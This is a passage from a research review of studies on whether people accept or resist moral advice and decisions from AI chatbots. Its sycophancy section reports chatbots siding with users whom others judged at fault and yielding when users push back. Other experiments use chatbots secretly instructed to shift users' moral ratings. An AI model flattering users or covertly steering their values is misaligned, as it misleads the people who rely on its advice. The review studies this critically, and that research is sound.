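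These studies measure blame after something has gone wrong, so they do not establish that people reject a machine beforehand because they would have nobody to blame. A direct test would keep the machine the same and vary whether a named official accepts responsibility for its decisions. If accountability is the problem, people should object less when an official accepts responsibility.

Accountability should matter less when a machine only gives advice, because the person who takes the advice remains responsible for the decision, but that person may still worry about being blamed for listening to a machine. Participants in Myers and Everett's studies said they would blame a person more for following an AI's advice than for following the same advice from a human. A doctor who trusts a chatbot's view on ending a patient's treatment might therefore ignore it, or follow it without saying so.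 A company's promise to accept the blame would do little to change her position.

### Checking rules and choosing them

Nyilasy and colleagues' research on moral compliance helps test these explanations, because a machine that checks whether others obey a moral rule has no more of a mind than one that chooses the rule. In their fifth study, 302 Americans read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour but could earn more by relaxing its standards. About half read that the company had already adopted outside standards and needed someone to enforce them, while the rest read that it needed someone to decide what standards to adopt. Participants then rated whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI).

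The average was 46.9 for enforcing standards and 34.5 for setting them, so participants preferred a human to make the moral choice but were close to evenly divided over who should check compliance. In their explanations, 35 percent of those who read about enforcement mentioned that an AI has no selfish motives, compared with 18 percent of those who read about setting standards. The shares who mentioned that moral matters need a human were 33 and 52 percent, respectively.

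The result suggests that people want a mind, or room for exceptions, mainly when someone has to make a moral choice, and not in everything that touches on morality. It fits most easily with the explanation based on moral rules, because a machine that enforces a ban on forced labour upholds a rule rather than weighing it against profit. But the difference between the two tasks was modest (d = 0.34).

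The earlier studies in the series found a clearer preference for AI, but their descriptions drew attention to human temptation. In one, participants read that bank executives' pay depended on profits. They rated the bank 5.24 out of 7 when an AI checked its compliance and 4.21 when a human did, and they suspected the human of worse motives.

Nyilasy and colleagues then tried to show that suspicion about motives caused the AI's advantage. They told some participants that the AI or the human had previously put profit ahead of ethics, and expected this to remove the advantage. This information made people much less willing to buy the company's shoes, whether the AI or the human had made the decision, but the AI kept its lead of about 0.3 points. Participants still attributed worse motives to the human, so the test could not establish whether suspicion caused the advantage.

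### Taking moral views on trust

People who reject a machine's moral judgment may object to relying on anyone's. In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference*, the philosopher McGrath (2009) asks why it seems odd to adopt a moral view solely on someone else's word when people routinely accept factual claims that way. For example, it seems sensible to believe that a train leaves at noon because a friend said so, but odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because the friend said so.

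Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, argues that a person who merely accepts someone else's moral verdict lacks moral understanding. A person who understands why eating meat is wrong can explain the reasons in her own words and apply them to new cases, such as whether eating eggs is also wrong. Someone who has only taken a reliable friend's word for it may know that eating meat is wrong but be unable to do either. Hills thinks this matters because people should be able to justify their conduct to others and do what is right for the right reasons. Her argument allows people to take moral advice, as long as they use it to guide their own thinking.

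*In Defense of Moral Testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that people often rely on others' moral judgment and are usually not wrong to do so. A manager choosing between promoting a friend and promoting a stranger may suspect that her affection is distorting her judgment. She then seems responsible if she asks a fair-minded colleague what to do and follows the advice. Sliwa argues that some standard examples seem odd because the person needs help with a question she should find easy, and that the fault lies in what led her to ask.

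Enoch (2014), in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, bases his reply on the risk of wronging other people. Suppose a voter is right 6 times in 10 about whether a war is just, while her friend is right 8 times in 10. If she relies on her own judgment instead of her friend's, she doubles her risk of error, from 2 in 10 to 4 in 10. Others may die because of her mistake, so it would be self-indulgent to accept the extra risk for the sake of her own understanding. Enoch can agree that she loses something by deferring and still conclude that she should defer.

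This reply works only if she has good reason to think the friend is more reliable, which is hard to establish when people disagree about the right answers. Enoch's reasoning does not require the more reliable judge to be human, but the same difficulty would arise in showing that a machine is more reliable.

An objection to any moral deference should apply equally to humans and machines, so it cannot explain why Myers and Everett's participants trusted a human more than an AI that gave the same advice. It could help explain why people resist both. In the donation experiment, most participants made the choice themselves, whether they could delegate it to an AI or to a person. In Antoniou's experiment, neither the chatbot label nor the economist label reliably made people more willing to accept answers to subjective questions.

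People also favour their own opinions on matters of fact, as in Logg and colleagues' airline-traffic task, so these results may reflect that general preference rather than an objection to moral deference. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to offer people factual and moral judgments from the same trusted source and test whether they defer less on the moral ones.

This objection would still apply to a machine that seemed thoughtful, rule-respecting, personal and accountable, because deferring to a human with all these qualities also leaves a person without understanding. A machine could partly answer the objection by working from the user's own values. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose an AI that takes account of the user's principles, and argue that it would respect and even enhance her moral autonomy. She would still defer to it about what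 her principles imply, unless it also explained its reasoning. If she could follow the explanation and apply it to new cases, she would have the understanding that Hills thinks deference does not provide.

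## How people seek and rate moral advice from chatbots

In most of the experiments on moral decisions, participants had not asked for the machine's involvement, and the machine often decided someone else's fate. People who ask a chatbot a question have chosen to consult it and can ignore the reply. Few would ask it for moral advice if they thought machines should have no part in moral questions. The argument's third premise is that people resist a machine's advice as well as its decisions. Whether that is true depends partly on how many people ask for such advice and what they do with the answers.

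### How many people ask

Some of the evidence comes from surveys. Ipsos' *Public opinion towards AI* (2025) asked 2,189 British adults aged 16 to 75 what they had ever used AI tools for. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a survey of 2,028 people, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) describes one of 2,000. Deloitte's *Digital Consumer Trends* also covers the UK. AI companies can count conversations instead. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier to sort about 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude.

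| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | ever asking AI for advice about personal problems | 18% of adults |
| Deloitte | asking generative AI for advice about personal problems | 26% of users |
| Oxford Internet Institute | personal and emotional support, such as help with decisions | 31% of regular users |
| AISI | companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year | 33% of adults |
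| Anthropic | asking what to do in one's own life | about 6% of conversations |

The first two figures are closer than they look. Deloitte found that 63 percent of UK adults had used generative AI, so 26 percent of users is about 16 percent of adults. Shares of people are harder to compare with shares of conversations. Someone who asks one personal question a year, among hundreds of requests for computer code, counts fully in Ipsos's survey but barely affects Anthropic's figures. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 49 percent of messages as "asking", but that category is broad, and only 1.9 percent of messages in the company's data were about relationships and personal reflection.

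None of the figures in the table measures moral advice. A man who asks whether to tell his brother about an affair would count alongside people who ask how to cope with a difficult boss. Anthropic comes closest, because it divided requests for guidance into nine domains, one of which was ethics. The four largest were health, careers, relationships and personal finance. The smallest of these had 11 percent of the requests, so ethics had at most 11 percent, or less than 0.7 percent of all conversations. But Anthropic classified each conversation by its most prominent topic, so a moral question about a marriage would probably count as a question about relationships.

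Anthropic also excluded questions that sought opinions in general terms. It would count "Should I report my colleague?" as a request for guidance, but not "Is eating meat wrong?" General questions like the second are closer to contested value questions, and none of these sources gives a figure for them. On politics, AISI reports that 32 percent of UK chatbot users, equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters, used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. Such research can include looking up a party's tax policy, which is different from asking which party deserves to win.

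Everyday requests for a moral verdict can be trivial. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a man who wore a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party, quarrelled with his sister-in-law about it, and asks a chatbot who was wrong. Ayad and Mitra generated 690 questions of this kind and put them to four AI models. No model refused to answer any of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65 percent of the time, while the other three more often commented on the situation without giving one.

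Ayad and Mitra argue that Jason treats the chatbot as human in one respect, because he assumes that it can make a moral judgment. Many users may do the same, but people can also ask out of curiosity, or to see how their own account sounds. In Ipsos's survey, 18 percent had asked AI about personal problems but only 13 percent agreed that it can feel emotion, so at least some people asked without thinking that it could feel. A machine's inability to feel seemed to trouble participants in many of the moral-decision experiments.

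### Ratings with and without the source

People tend to rate a chatbot's moral reasoning highly when they do not know who wrote it. An early test, *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni et al., 2024), asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to compare explanations of why certain acts were or were not wrong. Some explanations came from people and others from GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Without knowing the source, participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When then asked to identify the computer's answers, they did better than chance. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the answers may have stood out because they seemed so good.

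Dillion and colleagues (2025) made a more demanding comparison in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. They took 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* advice column, and had 900 Americans rate his advice and that of a later model, GPT-4o. Again, the raters did not know the source. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

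Neither experiment could detect algorithm aversion, because both hid the source of the advice. The results suggest that when people do prefer human advice, it is not because the machine's advice reads worse. High ratings also don't show that the advice was right, since a fluent and considerate answer can make a poor verdict sound wise.

People who consult a chatbot know the source of the advice, so experiments that reveal the source are more relevant than those that hide it. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm et al., 2023) reports four such experiments, conducted with 3,308 Americans soon after the release of ChatGPT. Participants evaluated advice on societal and personal challenges. Those who knew that AI had written the advice rated its author as less competent than did those who did not know. But they rated the advice itself no lower, and were no less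 willing to follow or share it.

A more recent experiment comes closer to moral judgment. In one part of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 801 Americans imagined a quarrel in which other people had judged them to be in the wrong. Each then read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. AI had written all the replies, but half of the participants were told that theirs came from another person.

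Participants rated the replies lower when they thought AI had written them. On seven-point scales, the AI label lowered ratings by about 0.6 points for quality, 0.6 for trust in the author's ability and 1.1 for trust in the author's moral integrity. The larger drop in moral trust is consistent with Myers and Everett's finding that people trust an AI moral advisor less than a human who gives the same advice. The label had no detectable effect on how right participants thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends, though the experiment might have missed a small effect. The replies themselves moved participants' judgments by about a point and a half, so people can rate advice lower because they think it came from AI and still be influenced by it.

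In live conversation, people may rate AI advisors more favourably than human ones. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a donation experiment in which people who knew they were talking to an AI rated it as more trustworthy than others rated a human advisor. Neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. The human advisors were other participants with no special expertise.

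### Following the advice

The most direct evidence of what people do after consulting a chatbot comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. In the study, 2,302 UK adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Participants in eight of the nine groups discussed a personal problem involving health, careers or relationships, while those in the ninth, a control group, talked about a hobby or interest. Everyone knew that the advice came from an AI and read an instruction to treat it with caution.

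Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group. The chatbot's instructions differed across the eight groups. Telling it to emphasise safety or to give concrete, practical advice made no reliable difference to how many people followed the advice. Giving it personal information about the participant raised the share slightly, from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, though many chatbots now have far more information about their regular users than this one had about participants.

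People did not become much more cautious when more was at risk. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62 percent reported following the advice. Luettgau and colleagues also scored how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the recommended action was, and found no reliable link between that score and whether people took the advice. But most participants had fairly low-stakes problems, so the study gives little information about advice on decisions such as ending a marriage.

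The advice did not make people happier than talking about a hobby did. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice felt better than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of people who followed advice about their hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change are more likely both to take advice and to feel better. The study therefore gives no sign that people follow chatbots' advice because it reliably improves their lives.

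Luettgau and colleagues report no evidence of algorithm aversion. But no participant received advice from a human, so people might have followed a friend or a counsellor even more often. The researchers also relied on participants' own reports of following advice, which may not mean very much. Six in ten people reported following advice even from a chat about hobbies, and someone advised to exercise more could take one walk and truthfully say that they had followed the advice.

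Even accurate reports would not show that people defer in Howell's sense, because someone may follow advice after seeing for herself that it is sensible. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the reasons given for it were bad. If people took the verdict purely on trust, the quality of the reasons should have mattered less. But bad reasons can also make the source look unreliable, so the result does not fully distinguish persuasion from deference.

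Participants were more likely to follow advice that they had found surprising. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the chatbot sometimes gave them ideas they didn't already have.

### When the chatbot agrees

A chatbot's answer may add nothing new because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or approve of what the user already thinks or does. The Decoder describes one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, in which someone asks whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging from a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

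Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average. On a broader set of requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48 percent more often than humans did. Maier and colleagues object that Reddit users tend to be argumentative, which makes any chatbot look agreeable, but Cheng and colleagues report that their conclusion holds when paid online workers supply the human judgments instead. The AI advisors that Maier and colleagues tested also affirmed people's plans more often than human advisors did.

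The rate of sycophancy also depends on the topic and the model. In Anthropic's data from March and April 2026, Claude gave sycophantic replies in 9 percent of conversations that sought guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. In these figures, sycophancy was most common on subjects where people's values are likely to matter. The company then trained newer models on examples of relationship advice, and the rate halved in a test on such conversations.

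Agreement with a chatbot can look like deference to it. Suppose a woman believes she was right to miss her sister's wedding. She asks a chatbot, which agrees, so she does not apologise. In a follow-up survey she would say she had taken its advice, but it only repeated her own view, and she might not have apologised even without asking. The weight of advice cannot distinguish agreement from deference here, because it is undefined when the advice matches the first answer.

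If she would have apologised after getting the opposite answer, she was open to the chatbot's influence and perhaps ready to defer to it. But she might instead have argued until it gave way. Anthropic found that users pushed back in 21 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15 percent in other domains. Across domains, Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without. In some of these exchanges, the chatbot may be adopting the user's judgment.

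A chatbot's agreement can still affect what people are willing to do. In a further experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

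These differences may have arisen because approval made people surer of themselves or because criticism made them more contrite. The experiment had no neutral condition to separate the two effects, because participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. If criticism caused much of the difference, a machine led people to think worse of their own conduct, which is stronger evidence of influence than greater confidence in a view they already held.

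People can also defer to a chatbot about how confident to be in a judgment they have already made. Participants often described the agreeable chatbots as "objective" or "fair", and in the experiment with source labels, approval had a stronger effect on those who saw its author as more objective. The woman who missed the wedding, for example, might become surer of her own verdict because she thinks an impartial judge has examined her case.

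Sycophancy inflates the number of people who seem to follow a machine's moral advice. It also hides resistance, since people have little reason to resist being told they were right. A better test is whether people change a moral judgment when the machine disagrees with them.

### Objecting to machines and using them

People can sincerely object to machines making moral decisions, as in earlier experiments, and still ask chatbots for advice. This is partly because permissibility ratings measure what people think machines ought to decide, while someone asking a chatbot for advice may only hope the answer will be useful.

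The machine's role also differs. When Bigman and Gray let participants choose a doctor advised by the machine, most did. People who consult a chatbot about their own lives are in a similar position to that doctor, since the machine advises them and they make the decision.

The people who object to advice from chatbots may also be different from those who ask for it. In Ipsos's survey, 63 percent disagreed that AI is a good substitute for human interaction, and 18 percent had asked it for advice about personal problems. These shares total 81 percent, so the two groups might not overlap at all. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to report following the advice. A population average could therefore combine strong resistance in some groups with ready acceptance in others.

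But the same person can probably hold both attitudes. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply to their quarrel rated it lower, but it influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

Attitudes may also change with use. In the last of Böhm and colleagues' studies, people with good experiences of AI advice were more inclined to prefer it to a human expert's. Bigman and Gray's participants answered in 2018 or earlier, before they could have had such experiences with a modern chatbot.

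## Whether machine advice changes moral judgments

If people give little weight to a machine's moral judgment, a chatbot that disagrees with them should barely change their judgments. Since late 2022, several teams have tested this by showing people advice and measuring their judgments afterward. In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign participants to read advice for or against an act, so any reliable difference between the two groups comes from the advice. Some teams also attribute some of the advice to a human, or vary whether it includes reasons.

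### Advice on trolley dilemmas

Three weeks after ChatGPT's public release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, tested whether its advice influences moral judgments. They first asked ChatGPT, in various wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers of each kind. Each participant then read one of these answers and a dilemma. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger into the trolley's path. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor.

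The team's follow-up paper, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gives the shares of people who thought it right to push the stranger:

| Named source | Advice to push | Advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% |
| Moral advisor | 72% | 17% |

The advice changed the majority verdict whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. The researchers describe the two sources' influence as almost the same, which fits the switch dilemma, where their effects hardly differed. In the bridge dilemma, however, the advice shifted judgments by 38 percentage points when attributed to ChatGPT and by 55 points when attributed to the moral advisor, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). People may have discounted ChatGPT's advice somewhat but still followed it to a large extent.

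Most participants did not notice this influence. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgment without advice. But their answers about what they would have thought on their own differed between the groups much as their actual judgments did. Because the advice was assigned at random, those answers should have been similar across groups if participants had been able to set the advice aside.

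The main weakness is that the analysis covers only 767 of the 1,851 people who took part. The researchers had decided in advance to drop anyone who could not correctly identify both the advisor and the advice afterwards. Someone who skims the advice is unlikely to remember it or be swayed by it, so dropping such people probably makes the advice look more influential than it was.

Krügel and colleagues also did not record participants' views before they read the advice. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asking 56 younger adults and 74 adults aged 65 to 83 to rate the sacrifice in both dilemmas from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). An experimenter then reminded each person of their answer, played a video of ChatGPT generating an argument against it, and had the person read the text aloud. When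 participants rated the sacrifice again, 32 percent had moved to the other side of the scale in the switch dilemma and 37 percent in the bridge dilemma.

Older adults reversed their judgments somewhat more often than younger ones (39 versus 23 percent in the switch dilemma, 41 versus 32 percent in the bridge dilemma), but the overall difference could be due to chance. Only 9 of the 74 older adults had ever used a chatbot of this kind, compared with 47 of the 56 younger ones, so the effect of age is hard to separate from that of unfamiliarity with chatbots.

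Tamura and colleagues had no group that read a human's counterargument, and none that answered twice without reading one. A move from 3 to 4 counted as a reversal, and some people near the middle of the scale would have made it without any argument. Others may have felt that the experimenter expected them to reconsider. Because everyone read reasons, the reversals could also reflect persuasion. Trust in AI did not predict who would change sides, which counts against simple deference to a trusted source. In both dilemmas, people who found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. In the switch dilemma, so were people with little confidence in their first answer.

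### Advice with and without reasons

In their 2025 experiment, Krügel and colleagues gave 1,269 people the bridge dilemma with advice from either ChatGPT or a moral advisor, and included an argument with only some of the advice. The arguments made no reliable difference for either source. When ChatGPT's advice was to push the stranger, 70 to 77 percent of participants agreed, depending on whether the advice included an argument. When its advice was not to push, 23 to 27 percent thought pushing was right.

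This result suggests deference. Krügel and colleagues think that advice gives people an easy way out of a painful choice, and that chatbots matter mainly because they make advice so readily available. But a recommendation given without reasons can also make people reconsider. Everyone who reads the bridge dilemma can see that five deaths are worse than one and that pushing a man to his death is terrible, so a recommendation may lead people to give more weight to a reason they already had.

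Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, looked for two signs of deference: that people follow an advisor more when they think well of it, and that a bare recommendation moves them about as much as one with reasons. The everyday dilemmas in the study set self-interest against concern for others. In one, a person has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it could sell for $300 online.

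In the first study, 189 people in the United Kingdom read advice on six such dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all of it, but some participants were told that the advisor was Frederick Shields, who has a PhD in philosophy. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. The label made no detectable difference to this effect, though the data are consistent with a difference of nearly 9 points in either direction. Participants still rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT and, when the advice was generous, as more trustworthy.

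The second study tested whether the quality of a chatbot's earlier advice affects how far people follow it. After giving a first answer to one of two dilemmas, 490 people asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. In one condition, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. It told one person whose teammates were not doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plants in the workspace. On a scale from −50 to 50, people in this condition rated its advice at −33 on average, compared with 38 in the other condition. All participants then saw advice on their original dilemma, apparently from the same chatbot. Their answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale, and the quality of the earlier advice had no reliable effect on how far they followed the new advice.

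Landes and colleagues chose these two dilemmas because advice on them had changed people's judgments in the first study, so advice probably changes a typical moral judgment less than these results suggest. Still, people were about as willing to follow a chatbot that had just produced nonsense as one that had not.

In the third study, advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice without reasons, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. The study therefore found the second sign of deference but not the first. Landes and colleagues conclude that people assess each reply individually and accept it if it seems good enough. If so, people do defer to machines on moral questions, but carelessly, without first deciding that the machine deserves deference.

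*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found the same gap between trust and influence among 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones, but they still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it put moral rules above consequences. These results weaken the argument's second premise, that people give a machine's moral judgment less weight than a human's, because much of the evidence for that premise consists of ratings of trust and acceptability.

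Even if reasons do little to change people's minds, they might affect whom people want to ask. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and worked out which option those values favoured in eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisors then answered each dilemma. Participants said which one they would ask if they faced a similar decision:

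| Advisor recommends | Reasons appeal to | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| the option the person's values favour | the person's own values | 31% |
| the option the person's values favour | a competing value | 29% |
| the opposite option | the person's own values | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative that starts from values they share. But participants could have produced the same shares by looking only at the recommendations and ignoring the reasons. Two of the three advisors recommended the same option, so people who wanted to hear that recommendation could choose either one, and together those two received 60 percent of the choices. The researchers also inferred which option participants favoured from the questionnaire, so some people who chose the third advisor may simply have agreed with it. The experiment measured which advisor people chose,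 not whether any advice changed their judgment.

A later stage of the experiment gives clearer evidence about the machine's role. Participants considered new tasks, such as responding to a hostile public comment or screening job candidates. They rejected all three advisors 12 percent of the time when choosing whom to consult, but 38 percent of the time when choosing which one could act for them.

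### An AI in place of the majority

A person who changes a moral judgment in front of others may only be avoiding their disapproval. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Asch's line experiment to moral dilemmas to test whether people feel the same pressure from an AI. They assigned 165 people to four groups of about 41, and everyone judged 18 trolley-type dilemmas.

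In the human group, each participant joined a video call with six people who were secretly working with the experimenters, and heard most of them answer first. In two other groups, the participant heard a synthesized voice that supposedly belonged to an AI but was actually recordings played by a member of the team. In one of these groups the voice gave only its answer, and in the other it added a sentence or two of justification, such as that one option would save more lives. The fourth group answered alone. On 12 of the dilemmas, the six people or the AI gave answers that the researchers expected participants to find wrong.

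Venerina and colleagues report average scores of 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without reasons, and interpret lower scores as more conformity. The score for the AI without reasons was reliably higher than each of the other two (d of about 0.8), which did not differ reliably (d = 0.22, p = 0.60).

It is unclear what this score measures. One passage defines conformity as the share of the 12 dilemmas on which a participant gave the same answer as the group or the AI. Another defines it as the average distance from "predicted" answers, with a smaller distance counting as more conformity. The predicted answers came from the group that answered alone. But the researchers scripted the majority and the AI to contradict that group's usual answers, so a participant who stays close to those answers has conformed less. Taken literally, the second definition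 would reverse the ranking and make the AI that gave no reasons the most influential source.

Venerina and colleagues' score probably measures distance from the scripted answers. That would fit their interviews, in which people who had heard only bare answers tended to dismiss the AI as poorly trained or soulless. A score above 1 cannot be a share of answers, so it presumably comes from the 1-to-5 scale that accompanies the dilemmas, although the method description mentions yes-or-no decisions. Even if so, the main analysis compares only the three groups that heard someone else's answers, so it ranks the sources but does not show how far any of them moved people from what they would have thought alone.

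The lack of a reliable difference between the human majority and the AI with reasons does not prove that they were equally influential. With groups of about 41, a 95 percent confidence interval for d runs from about −0.2 to 0.65, which is compatible with either a slightly more influential AI or a clearly more influential human majority. If the true d were 0.3, an experiment of this size would miss it about three times in four. To show that the two sources are roughly equal, researchers would have to set in advance the largest difference that is too small to matter, then show that the whole range of plausible values lies within that limit. With a limit of d = 0.3, they would need about 190 people in each group.

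After answering aloud, participants wrote an answer on a private form. In the human group, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent in the group that heard the AI with reasons and 0.8 percent in the group that heard the AI without reasons. Much of the human majority's influence was therefore public compliance rather than deference. One participant who heard the AI without reasons asked, "what is AI going to do to me?", and added that a crowd might judge them.

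The paper does not make clear whether the scores come from the spoken answers or the forms. If they come from the spoken answers, the AI with reasons may have changed more private judgments than the human majority did, but if they come from the forms, the majority's influence went beyond compliance. The experiment also compared six people on camera with a single recorded voice, so the sources differed in number as well as kind.

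If the scores are read as intended, the AI had more influence when it gave reasons, as we would expect if it persuaded people. But reasons can also make a source seem more knowledgeable. One participant who had heard the AI's reasons agreed that it knew more about morality than they did, which would be grounds for deferring to it. In larger experiments with written advice, neither Krügel and colleagues nor Landes and colleagues found that giving reasons increased influence. People may need reasons more when a robotic voice repeatedly contradicts what most people think.

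### Whether the change lasts

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, followed 53 people in Hong Kong for two weeks to see whether changes in their moral judgments lasted. Participants rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and was secretly instructed to shift the rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other four, a chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether cats or dogs are better.

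Forty-seven people also rated the acts again about two weeks later. The table shows the average ratings for the 26 of them whom the chatbot had pushed towards leniency on some acts and towards strictness on others:

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

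These shifts could have arisen without persuasion. Suppose a woman would usually rate the manager's conduct at 6, but gives it an 8 because her own boss has just annoyed her. Her next rating will probably be closer to 6 whatever happens in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is a serious concern here because the chatbot always pushed in the direction an extreme rating would tend to drift anyway. The average rating stayed steady after neutral conversations, but this does not rule out regression to the mean, because high ratings could have fallen and low ones risen by similar amounts.

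To check whether regression to the mean explained the shifts, Teng and colleagues looked at ratings from the neutral conversations, which regression should also have affected. They split these ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Just after the conversations, neither set had changed reliably, while the ratings that the chatbot had tried to shift had moved in both directions. The difference between the neutral and targeted ratings was clear for strictness (p = 0.008) but only just significant for leniency (p = 0.045).

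The two-week result is less secure. By then the high ratings from neutral conversations had also fallen, as expected from regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues interpret this stability as lasting persuasion. But if the ratings from neutral conversations were falling toward the lowered ones, part of the chatbot's apparent effect was disappearing. The researchers tested the two intervals separately, but a more direct test would compare the total change from first to last rating in both kinds of conversation. Their suggestion that the effect grew stronger over time therefore has little support.

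The experiment is better evidence of persuasion than of deference. The chatbot had instructions to work through questions and comparisons and not to ask anyone to change a rating. Participants had no explicit verdict to adopt, although they might have guessed which way it leaned. Nobody had the same conversation with a person, so five minutes of pointed questions from a friend might have had as much effect. On average, the chatbot softened people's verdicts without reversing them. The high ratings stayed well above the midpoint, and the low ones stayed below it. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the people concerned.

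### Advice about giving money

Changing their minds cost participants no money in any of these experiments. Maier and colleagues put money at stake in the donation experiment, where trust ratings were higher for AI advisors than for human ones. Each decision-maker entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice by text with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without advice. The experiment had 572 participants, including the human advisors.

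People trusted the AI much more than the human advisors, with averages of 5.64 and 4.35 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.92). Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking with the AI, £28.30 after talking with a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences in giving was statistically significant. The data were about five times as likely if the two kinds of advisor had the same effect as if their effects differed, which is moderate evidence of no difference.

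The two kinds of advisor recommended nearly the same thing, so this result doesn't show whether people resisted the machine's advice despite admiring it. When they named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisors £35.90. If everyone had followed their advisor to the same degree, the two groups would have given similar amounts. To detect resistance to machines, researchers would need both kinds of advisor to recommend a sum well away from what people already planned to give, and would then compare how much people changed their donations.

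The suggestions were similar partly because of the conversations. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision directly to the AI 20 times, it gave the whole £97 to charity every time. In conversation, it accommodated what people wanted and suggested less than half of that. The AI seems to have moved further towards its users than they moved towards it. Neither kind of advice raised donations above the level without advice, so the experiment shows no sign that people deferred to either source.

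Only 64 percent of participants with a human advisor believed they were talking to a human, which is another weakness of the experiment. The donation results were the same when the researchers looked only at those who believed it.

An earlier experiment found the opposite. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026; preprint 2024) compared human and AI advice in three games that economists use to study cooperation. In a stag hunt, two players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In a public goods game, players contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. In a dictator game, one player divides money with another who has no say. According to the preprint's appendix, players preferred human advice to AI advice and were more willing to pay for it. They also cooperated more in stag hunts and gave more in the other two games after human advice.

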